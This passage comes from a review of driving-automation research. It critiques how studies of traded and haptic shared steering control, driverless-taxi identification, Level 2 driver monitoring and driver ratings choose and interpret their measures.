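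The effect of the scheme depended on the type of fault (p = 0.036), so Bhardwaj and colleagues analysed each type separately. With Active Safety, they observed hits because drivers often refused to let go of the wheel when the automation tried to steer around an obstacle the drivers could not see. In Autopilot, the automation was already steering, so drivers let it avoid these obstacles. Hits in Autopilot occurred instead when the automation missed an obstacle, because drivers needed time to realise this and press the button.

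### Opposite effects in the car's path

Lateral deviation did distinguish the schemes. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated it for the stretch around each obstacle where the car was more than 1 m from the centre line, excluding obstacles the car hit. They also measured approach distance, which is how far before the obstacle the car crossed that 1 m threshold.

| Measure and type of obstacle | Active Safety | Haptic shared control | Autopilot |
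| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lateral deviation, visible to both | 2.71 m | 2.41 m | 2.40 m |
| Lateral deviation, hidden from the driver | 2.83 m | 2.17 m | 2.33 m |
| Lateral deviation, hidden from the automation | 2.69 m | 2.87 m | 3.15 m |
| Lateral deviation, average | 2.74 m | 2.48 m | 2.63 m |
| Approach distance, hidden from the driver | 9.0 m | 11.9 m | 11.2 m |
| Approach distance, hidden from the automation | 11.0 m | 9.7 m | 8.3 m |
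| Approach distance, average including visible obstacles | 10.5 m | 11.3 m | 10.4 m |

On average, the car deviated significantly less with haptic shared control than with Active Safety (p < 0.0005) or Autopilot (p = 0.049). The average difference between Active Safety and Autopilot was not significant (p = 0.087), although they differed significantly for every type of obstacle. The car deviated less with Autopilot than with Active Safety when the automation could detect the obstacle and more when it couldn't, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the average. The average approach distances for these two modes were almost identical for the same reason.

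These results suggest that the two traded schemes did badly in opposite situations, each when whichever was steering, the driver or the automation, could not detect the obstacle. Haptic shared control had no such obvious weakness, though it led to a later and wider swerve when the automation missed an obstacle.

Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret a low deviation as an efficient manoeuvre, but it can also mean that the car passed closer to the obstacle. Leaving out the hits also makes Active Safety look better, because its figure for obstacles hidden from the driver covers only the 47 that the car avoided.

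The experiment was small, and four in ten obstacles involved a fault. Drivers met a new obstacle every 40 to 50 m, so they had no time to become inattentive, and Bhardwaj and colleagues expect people to handle rare faults differently. They also note that Active Safety might perform very differently in a car without a mechanical link between the steering wheel and road wheels, where the automation could steer even if the driver held on to the wheel. The 28.8% therefore applies to this particular design, and other forms of traded control could do much better or worse.

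### Getting help after a takeover request

Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, compared the modes as drivers took back the steering. Thirty people rode at 100 km/h in a moving-base simulator and played Angry Birds on a touch screen while the car drove itself. This resembles Level 3 automation, which lets drivers do other things until the car prompts them to take over. In the experiment, the prompt came when a stationary vehicle was 5 or 7 seconds ahead. In traded control, the automation switched off completely as soon as the driver intervened. In haptic shared control, it stayed on at reduced strength and helped with the lane change.

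Drivers took about two seconds to respond to the shorter warning and 2.6 seconds to the longer one, with no significant overall difference between the modes. The modes were identical until the driver responded, so the mode could hardly have affected response time in this experiment.

The measures of driving after the response did differ. With haptic shared control, drivers steered clear of the stationary car earlier, which gave them a higher minimum time to collision. Their peak sideways acceleration was lower, and their position varied less around their own average path. But they also left less room to the side when passing the car, so whether shared control looks safer depends on which margin a researcher reports.

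The smaller sideways distance probably comes from how the automation was tuned. It always guided the car through a four-second lane change, but a driver who took two seconds to respond to a five-second warning had only three left. Drivers wanted to turn more sharply than the automation was steering, so they produced more torque conflict with the shorter warning than with the longer one. Van Dintel recommends guidance that adapts to urgency, which might remove this disadvantage without changing the control mode.

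The steering reversal rate, with a gap size of 2 degrees, did not differ significantly between the modes overall. Drivers made more reversals in shared control than in traded control with the shorter warning, but fewer with the longer one. Van Dintel attributes the extra reversals to the same mismatch between the automation's path and the one drivers wanted. As in the obstacle experiment, there were opposite effects behind the overall null result, but they are less certain here because statistical tests of interactions on ranked data are not very reliable.

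In 45 of the 150 traded-control trials that should have had a seven-second warning, the request came two seconds late. Van Dintel moved these trials to the five-second group, which left the two modes with unequal numbers of trials. In five trials, four of them in traded control, the car hit the stationary vehicle. The analysis replaced the data from these trials with the same driver's mean from other trials, which makes traded control look better than it was.

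*Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* (Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2020), a shorter peer-reviewed account, also reports the larger margin ahead and the smaller one to the side. Drivers also turned the wheel more slowly with shared control.

### The same mode with a different tuning

If adjusting a single control mode changes a measure a lot, a difference between two modes may also come from how they were adjusted. Three experiments with haptic shared control show how large these changes can be.

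*Analysis of human-machine cooperation when driving* (Mars, Deroo and Hoc, 2014) compared five strengths of steering assistance with unassisted driving, and also made the road harder to see with fog or by letting drivers block their own view. It used the steering reversal rate, the driver's steering effort and the average position in the lane to identify the best division of control. Cooperation was best with fairly weak assistance, though stronger intervention may be preferable in poor visibility. Stronger assistance brought no further benefit in steering behaviour, in how much drivers needed to look at the road, or in how they felt about the assistance. Here the measures were useful for tuning a single mode rather than for distinguishing between modes.

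The timing of assistance matters as well as its strength. Thirty-two drivers in a fixed-base simulator tried two kinds of haptic guidance, each in two versions. Continuous guidance always pulled towards the lane centre, at either normal or double strength. Bandwidth guidance switched on only when the car was about to go more than half a metre from the centre. One version switched off as soon as the car was back within that limit, and the other when the car was within 10 cm of the centre.

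| Guidance | Average distance from lane centre | Largest distance | Driver torque | Speed of wheel movements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.23 m | 0.77 m | 0.64 Nm | 4.4°/s |
| Bandwidth | 0.21 m | 0.60 m | 0.67 Nm | 4.4°/s |
| Bandwidth, back to the centre | 0.19 m | 0.55 m | 0.74 Nm | 4.3°/s |
| Continuous | 0.16 m | 0.59 m | 0.85 Nm | 3.0°/s |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.14 m | 0.55 m | 0.93 Nm | 2.7°/s |

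Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre on average, but bandwidth guidance was just as good at preventing large deviations. With continuous guidance, driver torque was higher but the steering wheel moved more slowly, so treating both torque and wheel movement as signs of effort would lead to contradictory conclusions.

The average torque for the strongest guidance also combines two different responses. Some drivers resisted the guidance and others almost let go of the wheel, so the standard deviation was 0.39 Nm, compared with 0.15 Nm at normal strength. Without any driver input, the double-strength guidance would have kept the car an average of 0.16 m from the centre, closer than the drivers managed by themselves. A small deviation from the path is therefore not evidence that a driver contributed.

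Zwaan's (2018) thesis, *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, gives detailed results of the experiment with fourteen drivers that Zwaan and colleagues later published. The drivers used the controller that was always stiff, the two that stiffened near a lane edge, and a soft one with a third of the stiffness. All four followed the same reference trajectory.

The stiff controller increased the average conflicting torque on straight roads and in wide curves, but the controllers did not differ significantly in narrow curves (p = 0.290). In wide curves, drivers spent 30% of the time in torque conflict with the stiff controller and 11% with the others. The type of road affected time in conflict more than stiffness did. On straight roads, drivers were in conflict about two thirds of the time, because the automation followed the exact centre of the lane and any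 steering away from it counted as conflict. In narrow curves, they were in conflict less than 1% of the time.

Steering reversals of at least 2 degrees showed the opposite pattern. On narrow roads, drivers made more of them with the soft controller than with the other three. On wide straight roads, they made the fewest with the stiff controller, and in wide curves the controllers did not differ significantly (p = 0.260). Zwaan explains that a stiff wheel restricts corrections that overshoot. Fewer reversals may therefore reflect a wheel that was harder to move rather than less work for the driver. Drivers applied more torque with the stiff controller on all four types of road, but their reported workload did not differ significantly between controllers.

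### Whole drives and single events

Whether researchers average over a whole drive or analyse single events, as George and colleagues recommended, can even reverse the ranking of the modes.

In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) had 31 people drive a simulated car at 70 km/h and change a CD six times along the way. An eye tracker detected when they looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. In the Backup mode, drivers steered themselves and the automation took over when they looked away. In the Forced mode, the automation steered and handed control to drivers when they looked away. The researchers note that some cars on sale already return control to inattentive drivers.

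| Median distance from lane centre | Manual | Backup | Forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average while the driver was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |

The Forced mode had the lowest average distance from the lane centre over the whole drive, but the highest while drivers were steering. The automation steered 76% of the time and kept the car almost exactly in the lane centre. Drivers steered the remaining 24%, at an average distance of 0.71 m. That contributes about 0.17 m to the whole-drive average, or nearly all of it. The low average therefore mainly reflects how long the automation was on, rather than how well drivers steered.

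Even the average for manual steering is partly a result of the design. The steering wheel was disconnected during automated driving, so at each handover the car's steering angle jumped to match the position in which the driver was holding the wheel. Cabrall and colleagues think this contributed to the large deviations in the Forced mode. A system that kept the wheel aligned with the road might have performed better under the same handover rule.

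One event in the experiment with continuous and bandwidth guidance reversed the ranking. Late in each drive, the guidance switched off without warning just before a curve. The table compares the largest distance from the lane centre in this curve and in an identical earlier curve, when the guidance was working.

| Guidance | Working | Switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Bandwidth | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
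| Bandwidth, back to the centre | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The strongest guidance produced the smallest deviations while it worked and the largest after it failed. Drivers recovered quickly, so a few seconds of poor steering would barely affect an average over more than seven minutes. Drivers whose torque record showed them pushing against the continuous guidance before it failed tended to drift towards the inside of the curve in the next three seconds, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.54 for the two guidance strengths.

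Even a non-urgent takeover can affect these measures. Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) tested 29 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds for *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*. The participants overtook twelve slow cars in each drive. In one drive they steered manually throughout, and in another they had to take over from a Level 2 system each time they wanted to overtake. The researchers measured the 40 seconds after each slow car moved into the lane.

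Average speed in this period did not differ significantly between the two drives (p = 0.14), but speed varied more after drivers took over from the automation. Their position in the lane also varied slightly more (standard deviation 1.45 m, compared with 1.39 m). Most of this variation comes from changing lanes, so a 40-second window may still be too wide to isolate the effect of the takeover.

The difference was clearer in peak sideways acceleration, which averaged 0.88 m/s² after a takeover and 0.73 m/s² in manual driving. It was largest when drivers moved out to overtake, especially during the first six events, and shrank as they gained practice. An average over all twelve events would hide this learning. Drivers could switch off the automation by turning the wheel more than 2 degrees, and Madigan and colleagues suspect that this rule caused some of the sharp turns.

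Dividing an event into phases can reveal further differences that an average over the whole event could obscure. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, Li, Xuan and Li (2023) had 40 drivers take over and avoid a stationary vehicle. They varied the warning time (3 or 5 seconds) and the traffic (light or heavy), but not the control mode. From the least to the most urgent situation, the steering reversal rate rose from 8.9 to 14.6 during the avoidance manoeuvre, but fell from 3.0 to 1.8 after drivers had returned to their lane.

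Van Dintel, by contrast, found fewer reversals with the more urgent warning. Van Dintel stopped measuring when the car had passed the obstacle, whereas Li and colleagues continued until the car was back in its original lane. The warning times, traffic and automation also differed, so the measurement window is only one possible reason for the disagreement. Reversals reported "during the takeover" may therefore come from different parts of it in different studies.

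Event-based measures often exclude the worst events. Li and colleagues ended the experiment after a collision and deleted the data, and Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated deviation only for the obstacles that drivers avoided. Researchers should therefore report the number of collisions alongside any average based only on successful manoeuvres.

### Does each measure follow the mode, the tuning or the situation?

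The table brings together the results by measure. A dash means that none of these experiments made the comparison.

| Measure | Between modes | Between tunings of shared control | Between situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | Bhardwaj and colleagues: no significant overall difference, but a large one when the driver could not see the obstacle | – | Bhardwaj and colleagues: more when the driver could not see the obstacle, but significantly so only in Active Safety |
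| Distance from the path or lane centre | Bhardwaj and colleagues: lowest with shared control. Cabrall and colleagues: ranking depends on whether automated periods count | Lower with stronger guidance, higher after it fails | Bhardwaj and colleagues: higher in Autopilot and shared control when the automation missed the obstacle |
| Variation in lateral position | Van Dintel: lower with shared than with traded control. Madigan and colleagues: higher after a Level 2 takeover than in manual driving | Lower with stronger guidance | Van Dintel: no significant effect of warning time |
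| Steering reversal rate | Van Dintel: no significant overall difference, with opposite effects at the two warning times | Zwaan: differences on three of four road types. Mars and colleagues: helps to identify the best setting | Li and colleagues: rises with urgency during the manoeuvre, falls afterwards. Van Dintel: falls with urgency |
| Torque conflict | Van Dintel: possible only in shared control, because the traded automation switched off when the driver intervened. Bhardwaj and colleagues: drivers also resisted Active Safety, a traded scheme, but the experiment had no measure of torque conflict | Zwaan: larger with a stiff controller, except in narrow curves | Van Dintel: larger with a shorter warning |
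| Driver torque | Higher with continuous guidance than in manual driving | Zwaan: higher with a stiff controller | – |
| Peak sideways acceleration | Van Dintel: lower with shared than with traded control. Madigan and colleagues: higher after a Level 2 takeover than in manual driving | – | Van Dintel: higher with a shorter warning |
| Time to collision | Van Dintel: higher minimum with shared control. Madigan and colleagues: no significant difference when drivers began to overtake | – | Van Dintel: lower minimum with a shorter warning |
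| Reaction time to a request | Van Dintel: no significant overall difference | – | Van Dintel: shorter with a shorter warning |
| Average speed | Madigan and colleagues: no significant difference | – | Li and colleagues: differs significantly with urgency, both during the manoeuvre and afterwards |

Of the measures in these experiments, distance from the path provides the most evidence of a difference between modes. The direction of that difference depends on what the automation can detect and how much of the time it is steering. The reversal rate seems to respond mainly to the stiffness of the wheel and the urgency of the situation, so finding no difference in it over a whole drive is weak evidence that two modes lead to the same steering behaviour.

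When traded automation switches off as soon as the driver intervenes, torque conflict distinguishes shared from traded control almost by definition. The size of the conflict is more useful for judging whether the automation's path suits the driver and the road. Peak sideways acceleration and minimum time to collision differed between the modes in the takeover experiment, but van Dintel tested only one tuning of the shared controller. None of the experiments in the table tested each mode with at least two tunings in the same set of situations, which could separate the effects of mode and tuning.

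## Measures taken from driving on public roads

In a simulator, researchers can put the same driver through the same situation in two control modes, but on public roads they usually have to compare different cars, drivers and trips. Most of the studies below therefore address the simpler question of whether a human or a machine is driving. Researchers have also followed drivers of Level 2 cars for several weeks, and regulators use some of the same behaviour to judge whether a driver is supervising the car.

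### Identifying driverless taxis at a junction

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SVBRD-LLM*, used a roadside camera to record more than 1,500 hours of traffic at a junction in Austin, Texas, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. About 15 of those hours included a Waymo. Software tracked the cars in these clips, and the researchers identified the Waymos by their livery and the sensor dome on the roof. They then gave the language model GPT-5 examples of the speed, acceleration, jerk, lane and headway (the time gap to the car ahead) of Waymos and other cars, and had it propose rules for telling the two apart. After testing and revising 26 rules, they kept 20. The table shows some of them.

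| Measure | Waymo | Human drivers | Accuracy of this rule alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of jerk | 0.65 m/s³ | about 1.2 m/s³ | 77% |
| Hard braking | 0.3 times per trip | 2.1 times per trip | 76% |
| Deceleration before a lane change | 0.52 m/s² | 0.14 m/s² | 74% |
| Headway | 3.1 s | 1.8 s | 70% |
| Position in the lane | stable | variable | 61% |
| Rushing through yellow or red lights | no | more often | 79% |

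With all the rules, GPT-5 classified 90.0% of the test cases correctly and recognised 98.0% of the Waymos (its recall). A neural network trained directly on the trajectories was 91.5% accurate. However, about 71% of the test cases seem to have been Waymos, as implied by GPT-5's accuracy, recall and F1-score of 93.3% (which combines recall and precision). Calling every car a Waymo would therefore have been about 71% accurate. The jerk rule is only slightly better than that, and the headway and lane-position rules are no better. The same figures imply that GPT-5 mistook about three in ten human-driven cars for Waymos.

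The same camera filmed both groups at the same junction, so a difference in location or equipment can't explain the result. But the camera viewed the road at an oblique angle, which distorts the measured speeds of cars moving in some directions more than others. This could create a false difference if Waymos used some approaches more often than other cars did. Some of the figures are also hard to believe. Human drivers supposedly braked hard twice in each passage through the camera's view, although the standard deviation of their acceleration was only 0.53 m/s². Tracking errors may have produced some of these braking events.

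For the traffic-light rule, Li and colleagues inferred the colour of the lights from whether the first car stopped or drove on, because the camera did not show it clearly. They validated this method by assuming that nobody ran a red light, but running red lights is part of the behaviour the rule is supposed to detect.

### Electric motors and smoothed data

The type of car could also explain some of the difference, because Waymo's taxis are electric and most other cars in Austin are not. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VTT*, trained models to distinguish electric cars from combustion cars using motion and control signals from 1,431 vehicles. The best scores were about 93% on car models absent from the training data. A version that used only speed signals correctly classified 92.6% of drivers in a separate dataset.

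Electric and combustion cars differed most clearly in how they slowed down. An electric car can use its motor as a generator, which slows it without the brakes. In the median drive, 85% of the slowing in electric cars happened without the brake pedal, compared with 1% in combustion cars. A rule that uses smooth deceleration to identify automated driving may therefore be partly detecting electric motors.

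The electric motor probably doesn't explain the whole difference in Austin. Wang and colleagues reached 93% by averaging over a drive, but their main models scored only 77 to 80% on single minutes. Li and colleagues used just five seconds of driving. Comparing the Waymos with human-driven cars of the same electric model would show how much of the difference remains.

Sensor processing matters more when the data on automated vehicles and human drivers come from different datasets. Many studies of automated driving use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose trajectories Waymo smoothed using later as well as earlier frames. This removes noise, but it also hides abrupt braking and small sideways movements. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with driverless taxis they had filmed from a helicopter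 in Phoenix, and found that it contained too few short headways and abrupt decelerations. They caution that newer driving software and different roads may account for part of this. Even so, comparing smoothed robotaxi data with rougher recordings of human drivers could show lower jerk in the robotaxis when both groups drive the same way.

### Machines that drive less smoothly than people

*Are you a robot?* (Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite of the Austin result, though in a simulator. Baidu's Apollo driving software and licensed drivers using a desktop steering wheel drove 260 matching pairs of one-minute scenes. A following car recorded video of the car being driven, and the simulator supplied that car's speed, acceleration, heading, distance and position in the lane.

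Their models were about 80% accurate using video alone and 93% accurate when they also had the simulator's data. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, since half of the scenes had a machine driver. The matching scenes rule out location as an explanation, and the simulator's data contained no measurement noise. But Apollo often braked and accelerated abruptly, while the humans drove more smoothly, so a rule that smooth cars are automated would have been wrong here. Whether the abruptness comes from Apollo itself or from the way the researchers connected it to the simulator, the models learned to recognise one program in one setting.

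Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, studied cars that are closer to Level 2. They compared human drivers with cars using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. To describe how irregularly each car moved, they divided its drive into segments and calculated two quantities for each segment, the average size of the jerk and its standard deviation. These were almost proportional to each other. After fitting a straight line with intercept a, Zhao and Yu defined a driver attribute for each segment:

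attribute = (standard deviation of jerk − a) / average size of jerk

The attribute stayed roughly constant during a drive, so the researchers treat it as a characteristic of the driver. It does not measure how smooth the drive was, because doubling every jerk value would double the standard deviation, the intercept and the average, and leave the attribute unchanged. In Austin, human drivers had about twice as much variation in jerk. The attribute would not reflect a difference like that if all the jerk values were larger by the same factor.

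| Dataset | Human drivers | Adaptive cruise control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CentralOhio | mostly 0.7 or less | mostly 0.8 or more |
| CATS | around 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| OpenACC | average around 0.7 | average around 0.7 |

A cut-off of 0.75 would separate automated cars from human drivers well in the Ohio data. In the CATS data it would classify a typical human driver as automated, and in OpenACC it would classify the average automated car as human. The datasets differ in their cars, roads and equipment, any of which may have shifted the values. Individual vehicles in OpenACC ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, so two cars of the same kind could differ much more than the two group averages did. Zhao and Yu conclude that traffic models should not sort cars into two classes.

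### Why identifying the driver does not settle who has control

Jerk did not differ significantly between the two control modes in the Delft experiment, which is compatible with the large difference found in Austin. The Austin study compared cars driven entirely by a machine with cars driven mostly or entirely by people, so the two groups could differ in how they braked, followed other cars and changed lanes. At Delft, both modes involved a human and an automated system, and the modes differed in how the steering was divided between them. A measure that identifies a machine driver may therefore be useless for distinguishing two ways of sharing control between a person and a machine.

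Identifying a machine driver also does not show whether a human could intervene. A driverless taxi and a Level 2 car might follow the same path at the same speed, but only the Level 2 car has a driver to supervise it. That driver might be watching the road or asleep, and the car's trajectory could be the same either way until the automation made a mistake.

### What drivers do when the automation is on

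To find out what supervisors do, researchers have to observe the people as well as the cars. For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent cars with Level 2 automation to 30 people in the Salt Lake City area who had never used it. The participants drove the cars to work for six to eight weeks while cameras recorded their faces and hands. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told participants not to use the automation.

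Cooper and colleagues could therefore compare automated driving with two kinds of manual driving: stretches where drivers had chosen to switch the automation off, and days when they were not allowed to use it.

| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with days without automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of fatigue | more | no significant difference |
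| Fidgeting | more | no significant difference |
| Texting | more | no significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | more | more |
| Phone conversations | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Drivers used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when people are probably more alert and less inclined to text. Comparing automated driving with driving that people chose to do manually therefore mixes the effect of the automation with the effect of these conditions. The days without automation are a better comparison, and they suggest that the automation itself did not make these drivers much more tired or distracted.

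The evidence for this is limited. Non-significant differences among 30 people do not rule out a real effect. Only 12 of the 30 were still providing data in the eighth week, and all 30 knew they were on camera. Smartphone use also rose from week to week, whether or not the automation was on, which a study lasting only a day or two could not have shown.

Cooper and colleagues coded what drivers did on video, so their results do not show how jerk or steering reversals changed. More recent data from Wang and colleagues, in which driving automation was on for almost half of the time, suggest that automation alters a car's motion. In one pair of comparisons, their models recognised a car's size more accurately during automated driving (a score of 56, compared with 50 when people drove) but its type of motor less accurately (80, compared with 84). Differences between manufacturers' control software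 may contribute to these results, so they do not necessarily reflect a general effect of automation.

### Torque and gaze as signs of supervision

Level 2 cars monitor their drivers' behaviour. In the Utah study, the Teslas, Nissans and Volvos warned drivers who applied too little force to the steering wheel, and the Cadillac warned drivers who looked away from the road. Among drivers who received warnings, the rate ranged from about one every half hour to almost two a minute, and it increased over the weeks. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance and silenced them by pressing gently on the wheel or glancing at the road.

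UN Regulation No 171 makes driver monitoring compulsory in the countries that apply it. *New UN regulation paves the way*, an article from the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, reports that the original version, in force since September 2024, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The car has to monitor whether they are looking at the road and trigger alarms after five seconds if they are not. If the driver still does not respond, the car has to bring itself to a stop.

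The rules are changing, and one set of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no participating country objected (United Nations, 2025). In January 2026, a working party endorsed amendments on hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, which went to the June 2026 session of the UNECE's vehicle-regulation forum (GlobalAutoRegs). With the same six-month period for objections, they could not have become binding before late December 2026. Another draft would let cars stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on certain motorway-like roads, at up to 130 km/h. When a car does not ask for this, regulators have to rely much more on gaze as evidence that the driver is supervising.

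The UNECE defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Neither torque nor gaze measures these abilities directly. Torque shows that something is pushing on the wheel, and gaze shows where the eyes are pointing. A driver who gives neither signal for long is probably not supervising, but one who gives both may still be distracted or may not understand what the car is about to do.

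The meaning of steering torque also depends on the control mode. In a car that uses torque to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, a light push confirms that the driver is there, and the automation stays on. In the Delft version of traded control, the same push could transfer steering from the automation to the driver. An analyst who had only the driver's torque data could mistake a routine confirmation for a takeover.

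### Investigations in the United States

The United States does not apply the UN regulation. Its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate cars already on the road. Two recent investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, and focus more on the car's errors and warnings than on whether it monitors its driver properly.

One investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars, some of which reportedly ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that, according to regulators, many drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. If these reports are accurate, they describe silent automation failures. A torque or gaze signal might show that such a driver was supervising, but not that they had enough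 time to correct the error.

The other investigation concerns fog, sun glare and dust. It covers more than 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA's engineers are examining whether the system alerts drivers in time to respond, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it does when it has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

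Investigators also use evidence of overrides. Campbell (2026) reported an override finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes separately from NHTSA, in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. An override is evidence that the driver acted on the controls and that the car gave this input priority, but it is not by itself evidence that the driver had meaningful human control.

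## Drivers' ratings and accounts compared with their behaviour

Crash investigators can tell from a car's data that the driver overrode the automation, but someone has to ask the driver whether they felt in control or understood the car. At Delft, 24 people each drove four runs in haptic shared control and four in traded control, with a silent failure in every run. George and colleagues asked the drivers seven questions after each run and tested whether the answers were related to the steering data in the ways they had predicted.

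### Seven questions for three properties

Drivers answered each question on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | What drivers rated | Property of meaningful human control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient control | having enough control over the car | ability and authority to control |
| Car understood me | whether the car understood their intentions | compatible representations |
| I understood the car | how well they understood its behaviour | compatible representations |
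| Working together | whether they and the car had the same goal | compatible representations |
| Responsible | feeling responsible for the driving task | link to a responsible human |
| Safe | feeling safe in the car | none |
| Trust | trusting the car | none |

The researchers added safety and trust because earlier work had shown that both influence how drivers judge their control.

Each question covers only part of the property it is meant to measure. A driver who has lost track of the traffic can still feel in control, and the control question does not measure situation awareness or workload. Drivers can report whether they are aware of their responsibility, but not whether an outcome can be traced to human decisions. "Responsible" can also mean having a duty, having caused something or behaving conscientiously. George and colleagues did not ask about these meanings separately because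 they thought doing so might confuse or bias people, and because they wanted a questionnaire short enough to repeat after every run.

### Fifteen predictions

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the ratings and the behavioural measures. The standardised slope (β) is the change in a rating, in standard deviations, when the measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Rating | Predicted link | β | p |
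| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torque conflict | Car understood me | negative | −0.344 | 0.001 |
| | I understood the car | negative | −0.130 | 0.203 |
| | Working together | negative | −0.110 | 0.307 |
| Takeover count | Car understood me | negative | −0.019 | 0.880 |
| | Working together | negative | −0.176 | 0.167 |
| | Responsible | positive | 0.182 | 0.900 |
| Steering reversal rate | Sufficient control | negative | −0.178 | 0.086 |
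| | I understood the car | negative | −0.038 | 0.720 |
| | Working together | negative | 0.061 | 0.565 |
| Maximum steering torque | Sufficient control | negative | 0.038 | 0.666 |
| | Working together | negative | −0.080 | 0.402 |
| Reaction time | Sufficient control | negative | 0.238 | 0.014 |
| Jerk | Sufficient control | negative | −0.148 | 0.083 |
| Minimum time to collision | Sufficient control | positive | 0.033 | 0.621 |
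| Trajectory deviation | Responsible | positive | −0.022 | 0.769 |

Only one prediction was confirmed, that drivers would feel less understood in runs with more torque conflict. Reaction time was significantly linked to felt control, but contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. The other 13 links were not significant.

With 15 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. A strict (Bonferroni) correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0033. The link between torque conflict and feeling understood remains significant at this threshold, but the link between reaction time and felt control does not, so replicating it is more urgent than explaining it.

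The 13 non-significant results are weak evidence that no link exists, because 24 drivers are too few to detect small effects reliably. Drivers felt somewhat less in control in runs with more steering reversals and more jerk, as predicted, and a larger study might confirm either link.

The confirmed link involves drivers' feeling that the automation understood them. Strictly speaking, that feeling was mistaken, because the automation followed a recorded path with fixed settings. George and colleagues point out that the rating shows how well the design happened to suit a driver's expectations, and that manufacturers could make drivers feel understood just by tuning the steering. A low rating does not necessarily mean that the driver performed badly, since a successful rescue in haptic shared control added to the torque conflict.

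### What each slope holds constant

George and colleagues estimated these slopes by fitting one statistical model per rating. Each model included the control mode, a separate baseline for every driver, and nine behavioural measures (the eight with predictions and the time spent in the opposite lane). A slope therefore describes how a rating changes with one measure when the mode and the other eight measures stay the same.

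This matters most when two measures overlap, as takeovers and torque conflict do in haptic shared control. If both made drivers feel less cooperative, their effects would be hard to separate in the model, and both slopes might be non-significant. The slopes for working together were negative for both measures, but neither was significant. This doesn't show that torque conflict has no effect on how cooperative the car feels.

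The models may also leave out some of the worst failures, because statistical software normally drops any run with a missing value, such as the reaction time of a driver who never responded.

The paper contains three inconsistencies that affect how to read the results:

- The formula in the methods section includes all the behavioural measures, but the caption of the table of results gives a formula with only one. The two models could produce different slopes. The caption for the exploratory results repeats the full formula, which is therefore probably the right one.
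- The slope between takeovers and responsibility is 0.182 with p = 0.900, whereas a slope of almost the same size between takeovers and working together has p = 0.167. For both to be right, the first estimate would have to be about eleven times less precise. A misplaced decimal point is more likely, since a slope of 0.018 would fit the p-value. The link would not be significant either way, unless the p-value itself is badly wrong.
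- For traded control, the text describes a positive link between minimum time to collision and feeling understood, but the slope is −0.253 (p = 0.03). George and colleagues cite the positive link as a hint that drivers judge the car by single events, so this part of their argument depends on which sign is correct.

### Why slower drivers might feel more in control

Drivers gave haptic shared control higher ratings for control and also reacted faster in it. George and colleagues first consider complacency, the possibility that drivers who feel in control relax and therefore react late. Complacency should instead have made drivers slower in the mode where they felt more in control.

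This comparison does not rule out complacency, because the slope describes differences between runs in the same mode, and a pattern within each mode can be the opposite of the difference between modes. But complacency is also unlikely because drivers had little reason to relax. The researchers had warned them that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in all eight runs. Drivers also gave their ratings after the run, whereas complacency depends on how they felt before the failure.

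The other explanation is that drivers who react late have to turn the wheel further than those who react early, and so may feel more strongly that they caused the result. George and colleagues connect this with sensory attenuation, people's tendency to perceive their own actions as weaker than they are, which might make a small early correction go unnoticed.

The data give mixed support to the idea that forceful corrections make drivers feel in control. The slope relating felt control to maximum torque was close to zero, but maximum torque covers the whole run, so the highest value may come from an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. In an exploratory analysis of haptic shared control alone, drivers felt more in control in runs with more torque conflict (β = 0.39, p = 0.01). Measuring torque during the failure itself would be a better test.

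That analysis was one of many. George and colleagues tested seven ratings against nine measures in three sets of models (both modes together, then each separately), which gives 189 slopes. They made no prediction for 174 of these, about nine of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance. They report 13 significant slopes among the 174, including two with p-values that round to 0.05, and did not correct for the number of tests. They present these results as ideas for future experiments.

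### Ratings of the two modes

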